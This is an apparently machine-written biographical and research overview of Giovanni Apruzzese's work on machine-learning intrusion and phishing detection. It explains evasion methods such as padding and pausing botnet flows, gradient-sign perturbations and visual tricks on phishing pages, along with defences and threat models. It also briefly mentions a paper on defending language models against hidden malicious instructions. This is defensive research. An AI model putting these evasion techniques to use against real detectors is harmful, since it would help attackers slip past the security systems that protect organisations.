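# Giovanni Apruzzese: career and research on machine learning in cybersecurity

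## Career, collaborators and awards

Giovanni Apruzzese is an Italian-trained computer scientist who studies how well machine learning detects cyberattacks and how attackers evade it. Apruzzese received a doctorate from the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia in 2020, moved to the University of Liechtenstein the same year, and by late 2025 also gave Reykjavik University as an affiliation. The bibliography site CSAuthors lists at least 50 papers from 2017 to 2025 in *Giovanni Apruzzese*. Their subjects range from hijacked computers and phishing websites to video games and satellites, but most concern which of the many attacks that fool machine-learning systems in the laboratory should worry organisations that run such systems.

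A spam filter is a machine-learning detector, a program that learns from labelled examples to tell malicious activity from harmless activity. Its developers give it thousands of emails that people have marked as spam or not spam, and it learns which measurable properties, called features, go with each label. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a filter learns to give an email two points for each link and three for the word "prize", and blocks any email that scores five or more. It blocks an email with one link and the word "prize", which scores 5. If the spammer changes "prize" to "pr1ze", the score drops to 2 and the email gets through. The rewritten email is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a model misclassifies it. Sending it is an evasion attack, because the spammer changed only the input to the finished filter. Tampering with the examples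 from which the filter learned would have been a poisoning attack.

The trick looks easy because the spammer can see the scoring rule, which real spammers seldom can. A threat model describes an attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. The spammer's goal is to reach the inbox. The spammer might know the full table of points, or only that some filter exists, or might learn something in between by opening an account with the same email provider and watching which test messages get through. The spammer can reword the message but cannot edit the provider's own records about the sender. Deleting the link wouldn't help, because the message must still get somebody to click. The strategy is the plan that follows from these conditions, such as trying one spelling after another. If the spammer can't see the points, an attack that worked at the first attempt may need hundreds of attempts,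 or fail. Much of Apruzzese's research is about what a threat model should include when the attacker is plausible.

### The doctorate in Modena

Michele Colajanni, a professor at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, invited Apruzzese to join the WebLab research group in 2016 and later supervised Apruzzese's doctorate. In the thesis, *Security Analytics and Machine Learning for Cyber Detection*, Apruzzese describes those years as a first look at how scientific research works. The degree was part of the university's international doctorate in information and communication technologies, in the intake numbered Cycle XXXII. The thesis is dated 9 March 2020 in the university's repository record, but it is unclear whether that was the day of the defence.

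In each of the years 2017, 2018 and 2019, Apruzzese co-authored a paper with the Modena group at the International Conference on Cyber Conflict in Tallinn and another at a symposium on network computing in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Several chapters of the thesis cover the same subjects as these papers.

The first half of Apruzzese's thesis is about building detectors. He begins by testing existing methods under difficult conditions, for instance by training classifiers on outdated and on recent data and running them on real data. In these tests, the classifiers had to recognise domain names that malware generates automatically. He then presents three new systems. One ranks the machines in a company's network by how suspicious they look, so that an analyst knows where to start. Another looks for pivoting, in which an intruder uses one compromised machine to reach the next. The third looks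 for beaconing, the regular contact that an infected machine makes with its controller.

In the second half, Apruzzese covers attacks on detectors, including altered traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), and then defences against evasion, poisoning and disguised phishing. Apruzzese claims in the abstract that the results "in some cases, solve the detection problems". This is hard to reconcile with two chapters on how detectors fail and how to patch them, unless "solve" means solve on the datasets that Apruzzese tested. Apruzzese also stresses that the proposed methods need little information and few assumptions, so large enterprises could add them to their existing defences. Apruzzese was therefore concerned from the start with what an organisation can use, and later applied the same standard of practicality to attackers.

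Apruzzese also spent six months of the doctorate in the United States as a visiting student in V.S. Subrahmanian's group at Dartmouth College. The thesis does not give the year of the visit. Apruzzese and Subrahmanian later wrote a journal article on defending phishing detectors against "gray-box" attackers, who know only part of how the detector works. The thesis has a section on the same problem, so their joint work probably began during the visit.

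### Liechtenstein from 2020

Apruzzese joined the University of Liechtenstein in 2020 as a postdoctoral researcher in its Institute of Information Systems, and later became an assistant professor in Data and Application Security. The starting date of the professorship is uncertain, but the university uses that title for Apruzzese alongside a list of teaching for the winter semester of 2023–24.

Apruzzese taught a seminar on information systems development alone and a lecture course on intrusion detection with Pavel Laskov and Irdin Pekaric. Apruzzese also taught an "innovation lab", a research seminar and a course on research methods with colleagues, supervised bachelor's theses, and co-supervised master's theses with four others, including Laskov and Johannes Schneider. A funded project on the security of machine learning in finance ran alongside the teaching from September 2023 to February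 2025 and led to work on automated trading.

CSAuthors lists Apruzzese at the Liechtenstein Business School, an unusual affiliation for someone who researches attacks on intrusion detectors. This may help explain a group of papers from these years that a computer science department would have been less likely to produce. Apruzzese and various co-authors asked practitioners about the security of electricity grids and about the European Union's AI Act. They also studied how people label data for security systems and compared security-awareness campaigns for human resources and accounting departments.

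Apruzzese has also scrutinized academic research itself. In a 2025 paper, he and Pekaric surveyed how openly researchers publishing at a large information systems conference shared their materials. Another paper, from October 2025, presented a large dataset of peer reviews, some written by people and some by AI.

### The Reykjavik affiliation

The most recent step in Apruzzese's career is the least clear. In October 2025, the organisers of an Association for Computing Machinery workshop on AI and security listed Apruzzese under both Liechtenstein and Reykjavik in their lists of accepted papers and reviewers (ACM, 2025). The workshop timetable gives only Liechtenstein, which may only mean that the organisers drew up the lists at different times.

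Cazzaro (2026), *Workshop on Real-world AI Security and Engineering for Cybersecurity Systems*, a call for papers dated 22 May 2026, lists Apruzzese as a member of the steering committee. It gives Reykjavik University, which had been the second affiliation seven months earlier, as the only one. However, the University of Liechtenstein's staff profile, *Dr. Giovanni Apruzzese*, which includes conference papers from 2026, still gives the title of assistant professor.

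These facts are consistent with a full move to Iceland, with an old Liechtenstein profile not taken down. They are also consistent with Apruzzese holding both posts, since a committee member with two employers may well give only one. In *The Joint Cybersecurity Master's Programme and Cybersecurity courses offered*, a presentation to students in January 2026, Neukirchen (2026) named seven people who teach on the cybersecurity master's that Reykjavik University shares with the University of Iceland. Apruzzese was not among them, but this does little to settle the question, because a new arrival might teach on another programme or not yet teach at all.

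Apruzzese probably had an affiliation in Reykjavik by October 2025 and treated it as his main one by May 2026. It is unclear when he started there, what rank he holds, and whether his Liechtenstein post has ended.

### Collaborators

Apruzzese rarely publishes alone, and the choice of co-authors tracks the changes of subject fairly closely.

In Modena, Colajanni provided the research group and support, while Mirco Marchetti seems to have shaped the papers themselves. Apruzzese thanks "Mirco" for repairing articles just before submission and for many of the ideas behind the most successful ones. He also thanks a "Luca", most likely the frequent co-author Luca Ferretti, for turning his rough experimental code into a working part of a larger project. Apruzzese produced most of his early studies of botnet detectors with this group, which also included Mauro Andreolini, another regular co-author.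 He kept working with the group at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia after his degree, and they published a joint paper on realistic attacks against intrusion detection as late as 2022.

Apruzzese's collaboration with Fabio Pierazzi also began at Modena. Apruzzese credits a "Fabio", almost certainly Pierazzi, as the person to turn to in the first year of the doctorate, when the two went over new results in the laboratory every day. Pierazzi was the first author of their 2017 paper on ranking threats and a co-author of the work on pivoting. In 2024 Apruzzese, Pierazzi and Aurore Fass examined what happens to an intrusion detector when attackers disguise their traffic while ordinary traffic is also changing over time, a process that researchers call concept drift. Organisations face both problems at once, but laboratory studies often hold one of them constant.

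In Liechtenstein, Laskov became Apruzzese's closest senior colleague. Their joint papers, which the University of Liechtenstein lists from 2022 on, broadened his range of topics. One examines what unlabelled data can add to threat detection, which matters in practice because labelling takes analysts' time. Another tests attacks on the machine learning in 5G mobile networks, and a third, written with authors from several organisations, surveys the role of machine learning across cybersecurity. Laskov also took part in the trading research.

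Schneider and Apruzzese wrote two papers, in 2022 and 2023, on inputs meant to fool both a classifier and a human. Most researchers who study adversarial examples look at whether the machine is fooled and assume that a human observer would notice little or nothing. Phishing attackers need to fool both, because a fake login page that gets past the filter gains them nothing if it looks wrong to the victim. In 2023, Apruzzese, Laskov and Schneider also wrote a paper on how to assess intrusion detectors in a way that is useful to practitioners.

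Apruzzese began working with Mauro Conti's group at the University of Padua at about the same time, and it has become his largest source of co-authors. With Luca Pajola and Conti, he published a 2022 study on cross-evaluation, the practice of testing an intrusion detector on data from a network other than the one it was trained on. He also wrote a series of papers on phishing websites with Ying Yuan and Conti, including a comparison of how Western and Chinese sites differ for detectors. The Padua group also brought an interest in what people reveal about themselves online. In one joint paper, the researchers tried to infer players' personal attributes from their records in the video game *Dota 2*.

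Fewer of Apruzzese's co-authors come from companies, but they are important to his research on real attackers. People who defend deployed systems have seen some of what attackers do, which an academic can guess at, though they see it through their own company's products and customers. The 2023 position paper on how attack research differs from what real attackers do included Hyrum Anderson, Savino Dambra, David Freeman and Kevin Roundy among its authors, all from industry. Dambra and Roundy also worked with Apruzzese that year on how users respond to phishing pages built to evade detectors. In 2025, Pajola and Simeone Pizzi were listed as co-authors from the company Spritzmatter.

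The largest of these collaborations is a 2025 paper on offensive AI, the use of AI to carry out attacks. It has sixteen authors, with Saskia Laura Schröer of Liechtenstein listed first and Apruzzese second.

### Award and service

Apruzzese shared ACM's Best Paper Award at the 2025 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISec) for *E-PhishGEN: Unlocking Novel Research in Phishing Email Detection*, a paper about a new dataset of phishing emails. Pajola was the first author, followed by Eugenio Caripoti, Stefan Banzer, Pizzi, Conti and Apruzzese. The workshop took place in Taipei on 17 October, alongside one of the main academic conferences in computer security.

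The reviewers choose the winner from all submitted papers. The workshop accepted 24 papers that year and picked four, including this one, for short talks based on their review scores and novelty. Another of the four, on defending language models against malicious instructions hidden in their input, had authors from the University of California, Berkeley, Anthropic and Google, so the competition was respectable. But a workshop prize carries less weight than one from the main conference, and six people share this one.

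At the same workshop Apruzzese was one of the "Top Reviewers", a group the organisers set apart from the rest of the programme committee. In 2026 he was on the steering committee of a new workshop, with its first meeting planned for Rome that September, on how AI-based security systems fail when organisations use them alongside other software and human staff. Cazzaro asked for experience reports from industry and for negative or unexpected findings, which many venues are slow to accept. Apruzzese's fellow committee members included Sadia Afroz of the security company Gen Digital, Andrew Paverd of Microsoft, and two academics from the sixteen-author paper, Vera Rimmer and Fabio Roli.

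## Testing intrusion detectors against limited attackers

A network intrusion detection system monitors an organisation's traffic for signs of attack. Early systems compared the contents of each packet, the small unit in which computers send data, with patterns that people had written for known attacks. Encryption now hides much of that content, and inspecting every packet takes a lot of computing power. Many newer systems therefore use network flows, which are summary records of individual communications between two machines. A flow includes fields such as duration and the number of packets and bytes, but not the content of the communication.

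Most of the detection methods in Apruzzese's doctoral thesis use flows. To find pivoting, he looked for chains of flows in which each machine passed a communication on within a set number of seconds. To find beaconing, he tested whether contacts with an outside address recurred at regular intervals. To find botnets, he used machine learning, mainly the random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees. Each tree puts a flow through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether it lasted more than ten seconds, then votes "malicious" or "benign", and the majority decides. During training, the program picks the tests that best separate flows already labeled malicious or benign.

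### The botnet attacks

In *Evading botnet detectors based on flows and random forest with adversarial samples*, Apruzzese and Colajanni (2018) trained a random forest on a public dataset of labelled flows, then slightly altered the botnet's flows. They concluded that attackers could easily evade such a detector. The dataset was most likely CTU-13. Two years later, the Modena group repeated the manipulations on CTU-13 and reported how far detection fell.

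In *Hardening Random Forest Cyber Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2020) tested detectors on CTU-13, a dataset of traffic from a network of hundreds of machines at the Czech Technical University in Prague, some of them deliberately infected. They trained a separate random forest for each of six botnet families, with twenty benign flows for every malicious one. They then increased the duration, bytes sent, bytes received and total packets of the botnet flows, singly and in every combination. The increases ranged from one second, byte or packet to 120 seconds, 1,024 bytes and 100 packets. The forests detected 96.8% of the botnet flows before the changes and, on average, 25.7% after them.

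The attacker in this study controls the infected machines and guesses that a flow-based detector monitors their traffic, but does not know its algorithm or features and cannot query it. He can still insert short pauses and junk data into the bot's communications.

Even so, the attacker cannot set each field as he likes, because some fields depend on others. The flow in this table is invented for illustration.

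| Field | Original | With a 2-second pause | With the pause and 200 junk bytes sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration (seconds) | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Packets | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Bytes sent | 600 | 600 | 800 |
| Bytes received | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Bytes per second | 500 | 250 | 300 |
| Packets per second | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Bytes per packet | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| Sent/received ratio | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

The attacker only wanted a longer flow, but the pause also halved both rates. If the forest has learned that slow flows are suspicious, the pause makes him more likely to be detected. A researcher simulating this attack has to recalculate the rates too. Doubling the duration but leaving bytes per second at 500 would test the detector on a communication that could never take place.

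Apruzzese and colleagues recalculated the dependent fields after every change. However, they edited flow records instead of rewriting the malware and recording its traffic, so they assumed that a working bot could produce the altered flows. The detectors' basic weakness does not seem unique to their set-up. In *Evading Botnet Detection*, Geiginger and Zseby (2024) also evaded random forests, as well as a second type of classifier, by manipulating selected flow features.

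### Three defences and their cost

Ignoring the fields that an attacker can change is the obvious defence, but it makes detectors perform much worse even when nobody is trying to evade them. When the Modena group removed those fields, the share of malicious flows that the forests caught in ordinary traffic fell from 96.8% to 89.7%, and precision, the share of alarms that were genuine, fell from 97.7% to 85.0%.

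Their own method in the same study replaces yes-or-no labels with probabilities. A first forest votes on each training flow, and if 69 of 100 trees vote "malicious", the flow gets the label 0.69. A second forest then learns from these probabilities, on the theory that less rigid decision boundaries are harder to evade. The second forest caught 51.5% of the altered flows, twice the original rate, and did slightly better than the ordinary forest on unaltered traffic. Average training time rose from 32 to 87 seconds.

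This is a real improvement, but about half of the altered flows still get through. An ordinary forest retrained with some altered flows among its examples caught 49.9%, so the more complex method did little better than a simpler one. Apruzzese and colleagues object that retraining requires defenders to keep collecting every variation an attacker might try. The comparison may also make their method look slightly better than it is, because the first forest had learned from all the malicious flows, including those set aside for the final test.

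In *AppCon*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2020) combined layers of detectors devoted to the applications an organisation uses. They reported that this mitigated more than 75% of the evasion attempts they considered, without reducing accuracy in ordinary use. This figure is not directly comparable with the 51.5%, because the detectors and attacks differed.

For the third defence, *Deep Reinforcement Adversarial Learning against Botnet Evasion Attacks* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2020) automated the attacker with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The program adds one or two units to one of the four fields, submits the flow to a detector, and repeats until the flow passes or the attempts run out. With up to 80 attempts, two versions got 98% and 99% of the CTU flows past random forests, and needed fewer than three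 attempts on average.

An intruder who never sees the detector's verdicts is closer to having one attempt. With one attempt, about 80% of the CTU flows still got through, but only 12% to 15% did on a second dataset, BOTNET. Even these figures favour the intruder, because the program had been trained against a random forest that was itself trained on the same network. Against a neural-network detector that had not been used to train the program, first attempts succeeded between 20% and 72% of the time, depending on the dataset and the version of the program. A single evasion rate is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker would achieve elsewhere.

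The defenders then add the successful flows to the training data. In the best cases, adding 1% of such flows raised the detection rate by nearly 25%. Apruzzese and colleagues write that the method does not degrade performance when there are no attacks. This is nearly true for random forests, whose precision on CTU fell from 99.1% to about 98.5%. The claim is less convincing for the neural network, because the precision of one hardened version fell from 89.8% to 84.8% on CTU, although it improved on BOTNET.

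### How much power an intruder has

These experiments made very different assumptions about how much help the attacker had. In *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to compare such assumptions. They consider an intruder who already controls a machine inside the network and wants to stay unnoticed, and list five elements the intruder might have power over.

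An attacker with power over the training data can read the examples the detector learned from, or add to them. An organisation that builds its own detector normally keeps these examples on a well-protected machine, and a vendor keeps them on a different network. An intruder could generate odd traffic and hope that it ends up in the next round of training, but could not check whether it did. Knowledge of the trained model is just as hard to get, because the model is on a machine that few people can reach. An intruder who took over that machine could disable the detector, and so would have little use for subtle evasion.

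Attackers can learn about the feature set more easily. Detectors that analyze network flows tend to use similar fields, so an expert can guess some of them, though seldom all. Apruzzese and colleagues consider partial knowledge realistic and think an attacker is unlikely to know nothing about the features.

Attackers can also try to use the detector as an oracle by submitting traffic and learning how it was classified. This takes one line of code in a laboratory but is harder in an organisation, where every test sends more suspicious traffic past other defences and the alerts go to an administrator's console that attackers cannot see. They may learn something if the system automatically blocks what it detects. They may also buy the same commercial product and practise on it, if they can find out which one the target uses and imitate its network. That takes money and skill, but a determined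 group could do it.

The last element is the depth of manipulation. An attacker can change the traffic itself, for instance by making the malware pause, or directly edit the features that the model receives, which requires control of the detector's own components. The group's own evasion studies fall short by this standard because they edited features, although malware could make the small delays and padding they used.

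The most realistic attacker therefore changes real traffic with partial knowledge of the features, no feedback and no access to the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues surveyed the attacks published up to March 2021 and found few that fit this description. Only about five of the nearly forty scenarios involved changing real traffic, and many gave the attacker full knowledge of the model or unlimited queries. They conclude in one place that "most literature" considers unfeasible scenarios, but elsewhere they say only that "many papers" do. They also saw an improvement in the most recent work.

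Realistic attacks can still do harm. In a 2019 study that Apruzzese's group rated highly, Aiken and Scott-Hayward assumed an attacker who knew only some of the features and altered real traffic, and detection fell from 99.9% to 70%. A poisoning attack by Li and colleagues cut accuracy from over 95% to nearly 50%, but it required reading and writing the training data, and Apruzzese's group judged it unrealistic. Ranking threats by damage alone would put the less realistic attack first.

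The ratings are informed judgements about likelihood, based on reasoning about how organisations usually install these systems rather than on records of break-ins. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), by other researchers, takes a similar view and extends the argument, especially to "dynamic" detectors, which change over time.

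### From attacks to the quality of the tests

If results depend so much on the dataset, the tests need scrutiny too. Labelled traffic is expensive, and for years researchers reused the same outdated datasets. In *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti complained that most researchers treated each newer dataset as just another separate testbed. Testing a detector on data from a second network can show that it has only learned patterns specific to the network it was trained on.

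In *SoK: Pragmatic Assessment of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, Apruzzese, Laskov and Schneider (2023) argue that practitioners distrust research on the subject because researchers mainly try to beat earlier scores and neglect practical factors such as hardware. For example, a detector that takes three times as long to train may be acceptable on a server but inconvenient on a small office machine. They reassessed existing methods under hundreds of configurations, in several attack scenarios and on four hardware platforms, and checked their claims in a study with security practitioners. They concluded that published research hardly allows anyone to estimate the practical value of machine learning for intrusion detection.

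Better procedures don't help much if the labels are wrong. In 2021, researchers reported serious labelling errors in CICIDS17, one of the most popular datasets, but its citations still rose from about 1,600 in late 2022 to 4,200 in late 2024. Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues, including Apruzzese as last author, therefore built a tool that lets researchers produce their own attack traffic (*ConCap*, 2025).

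A ConCap user writes a short scenario file that specifies the attacker's commands, the target, the network conditions and the label. The tool starts the attacker and the target in separate containers, which are lightweight isolated environments that behave like computers. It records the packets between them, converts these to flows and attaches the label. Labelling is easy because the attacker's container produces only attack traffic. Another researcher can rerun the experiment from the scenario file, which is typically smaller than a kilobyte, whereas CICIDS18, the successor to CICIDS17, takes up more than 400 gigabytes.

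The team first ran ten activities, from a simple ping to password guessing, in ConCap and on two physical machines. The number of flows matched in all ten, but the number of packets matched in only three. Most of the gaps were modest, but a file transfer took 4,910 packets on the physical machines and 1,675 in ConCap. The team then examined port scans and password guessing more closely. The content was the same, and they traced the differences to how the machines divided up and acknowledged data.

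They then repeated four activities 100 times in ConCap and ten times on the physical machines. Pings and basic port scans never varied. ConCap produced about 9% fewer packets than the physical machines in a full port scan and about 13% fewer in password guessing. The number of flows in the full scan had a standard deviation of about 1 in ConCap and 43 on the physical machines. ConCap was far steadier on this measure, although Verkerken and colleagues stress that it shares the unpredictability of real networks.

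Such differences may not affect detection. The team trained five types of model on password-guessing flows from ConCap and benign traffic from a smart home with about 50 active devices. The models detected practically all flows from the same attack when the team launched it between two laptops in that home. Models trained on the real attack detected between 89% and 100% of ConCap's flows. False alarms stayed below 0.1%. This is good evidence, but it covers only one noisy, repetitive attack, and the team presents it as a proof of concept.

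Another limit of ConCap is that it labels only flows, so it is less useful to researchers whose detectors read other kinds of data. It does not reproduce exactly the same traffic every time, and it generates only what the user specifies. For a realistic test, the user usually also needs benign traffic from another source.

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued in 2010 that networks vary immensely, so a detector that works on benchmark or generated traffic may fail on a live network. This objection applies to all of these experiments, and Verkerken and colleagues accept it. They write that anyone who intends to deploy a detector must test it on the network it will protect. They cite *The Role of Machine Learning in Cybersecurity*, an earlier survey by Apruzzese and others, in which practitioners confirmed that no detector works everywhere out of the box. But they argue that research can be valuable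 without aiming at deployment, and that many academics have no access to a live network or permission to attack one. They recommend combining generated attacks with benign traffic from the network in question, or from a good public dataset if that is impossible.

The answer is reasonable as long as researchers limit their claims, because a generated test gives stronger evidence that a detector fails than that it works. When the team used ConCap to run three software exploits published in 2024 against detectors trained on the corrected CICIDS datasets, the average detection rate never reached 60% and was mostly below 25%. An organisation that relied on such a detector would have good reason to retrain it, even without knowing the exact detection rate on its own network.

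## The argument that real attackers do not compute gradients

The Modena group evaded botnet detectors by making a few fields of a flow larger. Many researchers who study adversarial examples use a more precise method, calculating which small changes will mislead a model most. Apruzzese and five co-authors, four of them from industry, argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) that real attackers get by with much simpler tricks, and that researchers should take more account of what attacks and defences cost.

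### What the calculation involves

A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each part of the input. Each number gives how fast the model's error rises or falls when that part changes slightly. The standard one-step attack uses only the signs of these numbers:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y is its correct label and θ is the model's parameters. L is the loss, a measure of the model's error, and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The attacker raises a number in the input by ε where the gradient is positive and lowers it by ε where the gradient is negative, so each change increases the error. Researchers often repeat this with smaller steps and move the result back toward the original whenever it gets too far away.

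Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a phishing detector uses only the brightness of two pixels on a web page, a and b, and blocks the page if 3a − 2b is positive. A phishing page with a = 0.5 and b = 0.6 scores 0.3, so the detector blocks it. Because the page is malicious, the detector's error grows as the score falls, so we can take the loss to be 2b − 3a, which has gradient (−3, 2). With ε = 0.1, the attacker darkens the first pixel to 0.4 and brightens the second to 0.7. The score drops to −0.2, and the detector no longer blocks the page.

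The other three ways of moving both pixels by 0.1 leave the score above zero. Someone guessing would find the right one within four attempts. An image of a thousand pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, but an attacker can use the gradient to find a good one at once.

To calculate the gradient, the attacker needs the model's parameters. The example has only two, 3 and −2, but a neural network may have millions. The attacker also has to know how the system turns a web page into numbers. Without the parameters, the attacker can still work out the gradient if the detector returns exact scores. In the example, raising a to 0.51 moves the score from 0.30 to 0.33, which reveals that the first parameter is 3. The attacker can also train a substitute model, calculate its gradient and hope that the same changes fool the real one.

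Some detectors, such as random forests, have no useful gradient. A tiny change to a network flow usually leaves the result of every yes-or-no test in the forest unchanged, so the error stays the same. Gradient attacks may therefore not work at all on the type of detector Apruzzese studied most in Modena.

### From a seminar to a paper

The idea for the paper came out of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, from 10 to 15 July 2022. Battista Biggio, Nicholas Carlini, Konrad Rieck and Apruzzese's colleague Pavel Laskov organised the seminar. Dagstuhl's *Security of Machine Learning* (2022) lists the paper among the seminar's results.

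In their conference talk of the same title, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) recall that Kathrin Grosse opened the seminar with a survey of practitioners. When asked about defending their models against such attacks, many had in effect replied "Why do so?" Industry participants kept saying during the week that "real attackers guess". On a call between Apruzzese and Fabio Pierazzi on 22 July, the question became whether real attackers compute gradients.

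Hyrum Anderson had already been making a similar complaint. In a talk the year before, *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Anderson (2021) contrasted more than 2,300 papers from six years with a survey in which almost 90% of organisations said they were not equipped to protect their models. The group finished its preprint in December 2022 and presented the paper in Raleigh, North Carolina, in February 2023.

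### Three cases from industry

The first case is Facebook's defence against spam, which co-author David Freeman knew from working at its parent company, Meta. The defence has four layers, whereas researchers who attack spam filters usually assume a single model that reads a post and immediately classifies it. The first layer looks for automation, such as scripts that post faster than a person could. The second checks whether the account got its access legitimately, and the third looks for unusual patterns of activity. Only the fourth examines the content for things like nudity or hate speech, and the deep-learning models that researchers like to attack are most useful there.

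A spammer has to get past all four layers and usually can't tell which one stopped a post. The layers share information, so an account that looks slightly suspicious may get a lower posting limit. The system may ban the user, remove the post, ask for proof that the user is human, or wait. An attacker who sends thousands of test posts to estimate a gradient would probably trigger the first layer, and would get confusing feedback anyway.

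One of the paper's reviewers objected that someone uploading a bad image behaves much like millions of ordinary users. Apruzzese and colleagues agreed that a careful spammer who posts rarely is hard to catch. But a single spam post earns almost nothing, so professional spammers need to post in volume, which makes them easier to detect. This explains well why Facebook built its defences this way, but it is weaker evidence that they work, because the paper gives no figures for how many attacks each layer stops.

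For the second case, the group looked for adversarial examples among real phishing pages. A security company gave them records from a commercial detector that uses several image classifiers, for instance to recognise logos and login forms. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages. Among those imitating the 40 most targeted websites, it marked 9,174 as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Two authors went through screenshots of these pages until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples, after viewing about 4,600. The rest were unlike anything in the training data, often because a company had a new logo or had changed its background.

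The 100 pages contained simple tricks, often several at once. The company's name appeared in an altered style on 25 of them, the logo was blurry on 23, and images were cropped on 20. Some had no logo. Phishers have used similar methods for decades to stop software from reading text in images. The group concluded that these pages were unlikely to have come from gradient calculations, since an attacker with a simple method that works has little reason to use a harder one.

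I would be a mistake to read this as a survey of all phishing.

The sample contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so an attack that made it classify a page as harmless with high confidence would never have reached the analysts. The authors also judged the pages by eye, although researchers often design adversarial changes to be too small to see. Still, the case shows that simple tricks cause problems for a commercial detector. Apruzzese later ran experiments on whether the same pages also fool people.

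The third case is a 2021 contest in which teams had to alter ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. After each query, the detectors returned a probability that the page was phishing, which is more than most real attackers see. Four teams evaded every detector with every page, so the number of queries decided the ranking.

| Place | Queries | Last submission |
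|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | Day 42 |
| Second | 343 | Day 41 |
| Third | 608 | Day 12 |
| Fourth | 9,982 | Day 42 or shortly before |

Researchers usually measure the effort of an attack by its number of queries, and by that measure the winners were the most efficient. But the third-placed contestant, working alone, submitted first and had finished before the top two teams submitted anything. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, finished on the last day. The fourth team probably automated most of its work, so its thousands of queries may have taken little human effort.

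Apruzzese and colleagues say that the working times of the first and third teams differed by a factor of eight. Two people for 42 days against one person for 12 is a factor of seven, assuming that everyone worked throughout. The winners made their first submission on day 31, and nobody recorded what they did before then. The ranking also influenced the teams, because it showed them how few queries they needed to win. The contest therefore supports the point that the number of queries is a poor measure of effort, but it doesn't support any particular estimate of the labour.

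### What researchers were studying

The group then reviewed the 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Of these, 78 considered only deep learning, meaning neural networks. Most (63%) dealt with images, and only 5% with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. About 80% tested models the researchers had built themselves, and none attacked a real system whose workings and responses are hidden from ordinary users, as Facebook's are.

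More than half of the papers measured the demands or drawbacks of their methods, usually the number of queries for attacks and the loss of performance for defences. Only three gave a cost in money, for items such as projectors or paid queries, and Apruzzese and colleagues say in their talk that none measured human effort. About half released their code, and the share rose from roughly 25% in 2019 to 65% in 2021.

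The vocabulary was also inconsistent. Researchers call an attack "white-box" if the attacker knows everything about the model and "black-box" if the attacker knows nothing, but they disagree about what "everything" includes. One paper's "gray-box" attacker, who knew the model but not its training data, matched another paper's "white-box" attacker. Two attacks with the same label may therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

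The authors stress that each paper can be sound on its own, and that the problem is the overall choice of subjects. Their review excludes workshops and machine-learning conferences, so its percentages apply only to leading security research.

### The four positions

On the project's website, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, the group announces five positions. The paper itself contains four, as does the talk.

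The first is that a threat model must describe what the attacker knows and can do with respect to every component of a system. Apruzzese had already described attackers' powers this way in his work on intrusion detection. The group asks researchers to replace labels such as "white box" and "black box" with "perfect", "limited" or "zero" knowledge, and to specify whether an attacker can read a component, change it or only send it queries. An attacker who knows a model perfectly but does not know how the system prepares the model's inputs has limited knowledge of the system.

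The second position is that threat models must include costs for both sides. The defender estimates how likely an attack is by comparing what the attacker would gain with what the attack would cost. Likelihood and potential damage together give the risk, which the defender compares with the price of a countermeasure, including its upkeep. A devastating attack may not justify an expensive defence if hardly anyone would attempt it.

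This calculation should include labour, which the group suggests estimating from the time needed to write the attack's code. In an online discussion reproduced in the paper, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that the optimisation takes few resources and that most of the effort goes into building a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving a recognisable pattern. This weakens the idea that gradients are too demanding to compute, but strengthens the case for counting engineering time. Earlier in the same discussion, Biggio had said that optimised attacks may still help to find blind spots, even in complex systems. Apruzzese and colleagues thought both had a point, since Berlin was talking about large-scale attacks and academics often study subtle ones.

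The third position is that companies and academics must work together. Few companies will publish their detectors, but they could release simplified diagrams, pay outsiders for finding flaws and answer researchers' requests. The fourth is that researchers should release code in a "just culture", which treats mistakes as something to learn from. The group's example is DeepSec, a platform for testing attacks and defences. Other researchers found flaws in its evaluation partly because its developers had published the code, and the field learned from those flaws.

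Edward Raff, Michel Benaroch and Andrew Farris took up the question of cost from a company's side. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, published at a 2025 conference on AI and ethics, Raff, Benaroch and Farris call the earlier paper "seminal" and ask when a company should pay for a robust model, one that is harder to fool but usually less accurate. If all errors cost the same, their break-even condition is:

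z = A · p

A is the ordinary model's accuracy, p is the share of inputs that are attacks, and z is the most accuracy the company can give up for a robust model without making more errors overall. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, z is 0.95 percentage points. Out of 10,000 inputs, the ordinary model gets 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones wrong and misses all 100 attacks, for a total of 595 errors, the same number as a robust model with 94.05% accuracy.

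Robust training can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, so they think most companies should first try measures such as restricting access or auditing predictions. The result depends heavily on the assumption that a missed attack costs the same as an ordinary error. If a missed attack costs ten times as much, the same reasoning makes a robust model worthwhile down to an accuracy of about 86%. A bank that loses large sums to fraud could reasonably reach a different conclusion from a shop that sorts product photos.

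### Whether the title is true

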